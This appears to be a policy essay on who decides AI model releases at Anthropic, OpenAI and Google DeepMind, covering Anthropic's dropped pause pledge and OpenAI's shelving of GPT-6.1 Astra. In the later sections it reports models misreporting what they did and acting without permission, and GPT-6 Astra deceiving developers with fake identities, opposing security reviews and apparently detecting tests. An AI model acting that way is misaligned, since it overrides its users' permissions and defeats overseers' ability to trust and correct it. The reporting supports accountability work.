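In the simplest case, a Risk Report covering the model is due. Anthropic's experts draft it, ask colleagues to look for weaknesses, and usually consult trusted outsiders. The worried employees can object at this stage, and their comments go with the report to the chief executive and the RSO, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors and trustees might therefore not see the objections until the model was in use.

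Anthropic doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. The policy most naturally reads as requiring both to approve, which would give the RSO a veto. But it also doesn't specify who appoints or can remove the RSO. If the chief executive can remove the RSO, the veto depends on the officer's willingness to lose the job. A co-founder with a large shareholding could probably afford to lose it, while a middle manager might not. Readers need the officer's name, or at least their seniority, to judge whether the veto is real.

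The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if comparison with competitors' risks plays "a major role" in the case for going ahead. Anthropic doesn't say who judges whether it does. The RSO's duties include interpreting the policy, so the RSO may be the one who decides whether the board and the trust must approve a report that the RSO is about to approve.

The procedure is less clear if the model is ready between Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes only every three to six months. For a significantly more capable model, the company promises a separate risk analysis but doesn't specify who approves it. The RSO's duties include approving "relevant" deployment decisions, which presumably covers this one. Anthropic's description of that duty doesn't include the chief executive, so a release might need two people's approval if it coincides with a Risk Report but only one person's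 if it doesn't.

Outside reviewers can't stop the model either. When Anthropic commissions a full external review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments can embarrass the company, but the policy doesn't require it to wait for them.

### OpenAI: advice that leadership can reject

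Worried employees at OpenAI would want the support of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI says the group can recommend deploying a model, running more tests or strengthening protections. But OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice and release the model anyway.

In its February 2025 update for the Paris summit, OpenAI wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, which is a stronger power than the "oversight" mentioned in the framework. However, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified only that the committee had formally requested delays, which leaves some doubt about whether the company could have refused.

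This procedure probably still applied in autumn 2026. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 framework in September, and no rewritten version was known by early December.

The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* is vaguer about who decides. OpenAI writes that a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved" for further development and internal use, but doesn't say who approves it. It is also unclear whether the directors of OpenAI's Irish company could block a European release that OpenAI's leadership wanted.

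Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, is probably the company's best-known safety official, but she would make the final decision on a release only if the chief executive had delegated it to her.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares the assessment | Internal experts | Specialists under the head of safety, by the company's August 2026 account |
| Advises | Colleagues and, usually, outside experts | The SAG, sometimes with outside experts |
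| Approves | The chief executive and the RSO | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Can overrule or delay | The board and the trust, if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks; otherwise nobody under the policy | The board can reverse a decision, and its safety committee can delay a release |
| Can learn of it afterwards | The board, the trust and at least 200 employees, who get the full report | Employees, who may request a summary of the SAG's advice |

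### Google DeepMind: three possible bodies

Much less is public about Google DeepMind. Its unidentified "governance function" could be the Launch Review forum or either of the two councils that version 2.0 of its framework gave as examples. Those councils were to approve response plans for models that had reached a threshold, which isn't quite the same as approving a release.

Google DeepMind's employees presumably know which body to approach, but an outsider who obtained one council's membership list could easily credit or blame the wrong people.

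### Who dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't keep risks at an acceptable level. Version 3.0, released on 24 February, removed that language. Williams and Freund point out that the pledge had always been conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. But they think Anthropic gave people the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it.

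Jared Kaplan publicly defended the change to TIME, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new version, defended it in a long blog post. News summaries can easily omit these names. Semafor attributed to "one executive" the argument that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and quoted "a board member" who had written against Anthropic tying itself to the mast. Karnofsky is not known to sit on Anthropic's board, so either a board member also wrote about the change or Semafor's description was wrong.

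The board probably made the final decision. Under Anthropic's current rule, the board approves changes to the policy. If the same rule applied in February, neither Kaplan nor Karnofsky approved the change, unless one of them was also a director. The changelog doesn't settle this, because its entry for version 3.0 only describes the update as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation.

It is unclear whether Kaplan spoke as RSO or as chief science officer. He held both posts when Anthropic last confirmed him as RSO, 16 months earlier. The RSO and the chief executive must propose any policy change together, while the chief science officer has no formal role. If Kaplan was still RSO, then on a literal reading of the policy he could have blocked the rewrite by refusing to propose it, and in the interview he was defending his own proposal. If someone else had become RSO by then, the public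 never heard from the person responsible for carrying out the old pledge.

Karnofsky's case shows that an accurate name can still mislead readers about who decides. He probably influenced the text more than anyone else, but his known job title, "member of technical staff", gives him no vote on it. Critics who blamed only him would be blaming the drafter for the directors' decision.

The two men's statements did give outsiders a fuller explanation. In his post, Karnofsky acknowledged that moving away from the implied commitment to pause was the biggest change, and said that sufficient regulation didn't look likely. This gave Williams and Freund something specific to dispute, and they replied that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for it. Most of Anthropic's reasoning would have been public anyway, because the company set out its argument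 about competitors in the policy itself. The signed post probably added detail and candour, but a rule requiring Anthropic to name its RSO would not have produced that post, since Karnofsky isn't known to have held the role.

Anthropic corrected or clarified parts of the policy soon afterwards. Version 3.1, released 37 days later, explained that the company may consider pausing even outside the situations the policy lists. Version 3.2, released on 29 April, let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Both changes address concerns that Williams and Freund had raised, but nothing shows that pressure on Kaplan or Karnofsky led to them. Critics could have objected to the text just as strongly if no individual had been publicly linked to it. As of version 3.4, Anthropic had not adopted Williams and Freund's suggestion that the board approve every model above a certain capability level.

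The change had no publicly known consequences for Kaplan, Karnofsky or any director. The company's reputation suffered because some people lost trust in its commitments.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Jain told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

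*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the news later that day. Jain again gave the explanation, but the reports attribute the decision to the company. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* says OpenAI chose not to release the model, and *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) refers to "OpenAI's seemingly unilateral decision". No known report identifies the person who made the decision.

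OpenAI's framework doesn't show who made the decision either, because the decision may have fallen outside it. None of the three risk areas in the *Preparedness Framework* is about dishonesty or acting without permission, the problems Jain described. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover deception and unauthorised action, as part of the risk of losing control of a model, but OpenAI calls most of those risk levels exploratory. The model would probably also have needed a cyber review, given its predecessor's capabilities. Even so, the chief executive could have shelved it on the SAG's advice, which would make Jain a spokesperson for the decision, or she could have made the decision herself by stopping the model before it reached the SAG or the chief executive.

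It isn't clear what OpenAI decided. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a delay, while Zeff reports that OpenAI was scrapping the release to concentrate on later models. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a cancellation but adds that OpenAI could still launch the model later. A short, dated statement of the decision would have resolved this.

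OpenAI announced several other major safety decisions in the same six weeks without specifying who made them. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and released GPT-6 Astra two days later. It paused training of its most advanced models in the week before it shelved the newer version. OpenAI refers to the decision-maker as "we" in its announcements, and journalists write "OpenAI" in their reports.

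The public got a useful explanation of the shelving, and having a named official give it probably made it more specific and credible. But the case is weak evidence for a disclosure rule, because OpenAI put Jain forward itself on the day the story broke, and reporters didn't need a published list to find her. OpenAI could also have issued the same two findings through an unnamed spokesperson.

OpenAI had already decided not to release the model when the Journal published its story. The researchers who raised concerns seem to have mattered most, and the reports don't name them. Public naming can therefore misdirect credit as well as blame. If OpenAI had overruled those researchers and the model had caused harm, Jain would have been the one named in the newspapers, consistent with the scapegoat objection.

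The shelving, too, mainly affected the company. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to news about safety problems. No one is known to have gained or lost a job over the decision.

The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September is arguably a better test of accountability, because releasing a model puts people outside the company at risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which announced the launch, described the model as the most capable the company had broadly deployed. On the day OpenAI shelved the successor, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In some of these attacks, according to Jackson, the model created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security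 reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the results don't prove that it would behave this way in real use.

An outsider might reasonably ask whoever approved that release what they knew about this behaviour and whether they would make the same decision again. Under the framework, that person is either Sam Altman, the chief executive, or a delegate, but nothing public shows which. Knowing Jain's name doesn't tell an outsider who approved the release, although she may well know.

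Jackson argues, more fundamentally, that no private company should decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because companies gain financially from having the best model on the market. He holds this even though OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looked right, and he wants governments to assess models and decide instead. If he is right, identifying the decision-maker inside OpenAI would only modestly improve a system that gives the decision to the wrong institution. But a government regulator would also need to know whom to question at the company, and whether to name the decision-maker would be an issue for the regulator too.

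### What to publish beside a name

Readers can tell whether a named person makes the decisions when the developer also publishes that person's powers, their reporting line and a record of their decisions. Some of this information was missing in both 2026 cases.

| Published beside the name | What it would show about Anthropic's pledge | What it would show about GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Whether the RSO could have blocked the change | Whether Jain could withhold the model herself |
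| Reporting line | Whether the RSO answers to the chief executive, who has to co-propose changes | Whether Jain answers to someone who is also responsible for launches |
| Record of decisions | Who proposed and approved version 3.0, and when | Who made the decision, on whose advice, and whether it was final |

A list of duties like the RSO's isn't enough to show someone's powers. A developer would also have to state what happens when the people involved disagree, who can overrule whom, and who decides when an officeholder is away.

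Reporting lines are easy to publish but go out of date quickly. Outsiders learned of Jain's reporting line in July only from a leaked memo. Reporting lines matter most for people with a veto, because a manager who controls their pay or can move them to another job can penalize them for using it.

A record of decisions could be very short. Tern Labs, the fictional company whose safety officer advised against a release, could have published: "The Model Risk Officer advised against release on 12 February. The chief executive approved it on 14 February." Those two sentences would have protected the officer from blame for a decision she had opposed, and they contain nothing about the model that an attacker could use.

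The main objection to such a record is that advisers may be less frank if the public can read their advice. To protect themselves, they might recommend delay whenever they have any doubt, or raise their real concerns in unrecorded conversations. Publishing only a committee's collective recommendation would reduce this problem but not remove it. Another difficulty is that many decisions about a model have no clear date. Engineers repeatedly test and retrain it, and a launch can slip for several reasons at once. A developer could limit the record to releases of models that have crossed a threshold and to planned releases that it called off for safety reasons.

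Anthropic and OpenAI already produce some of the material. Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to explain how it decided to use certain powerful models internally between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. OpenAI employees can already request the Safety Advisory Group summary, and the company could publish a version that names whoever made the final decision. Doing this for each major release would take little extra work.

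If a developer were willing to publish only one of these things, the record of decisions would be the most useful, even without the advisers' names. A statement that the chief executive had released a model against the safety committee's advice would show who made the decision and that the committee disagreed.
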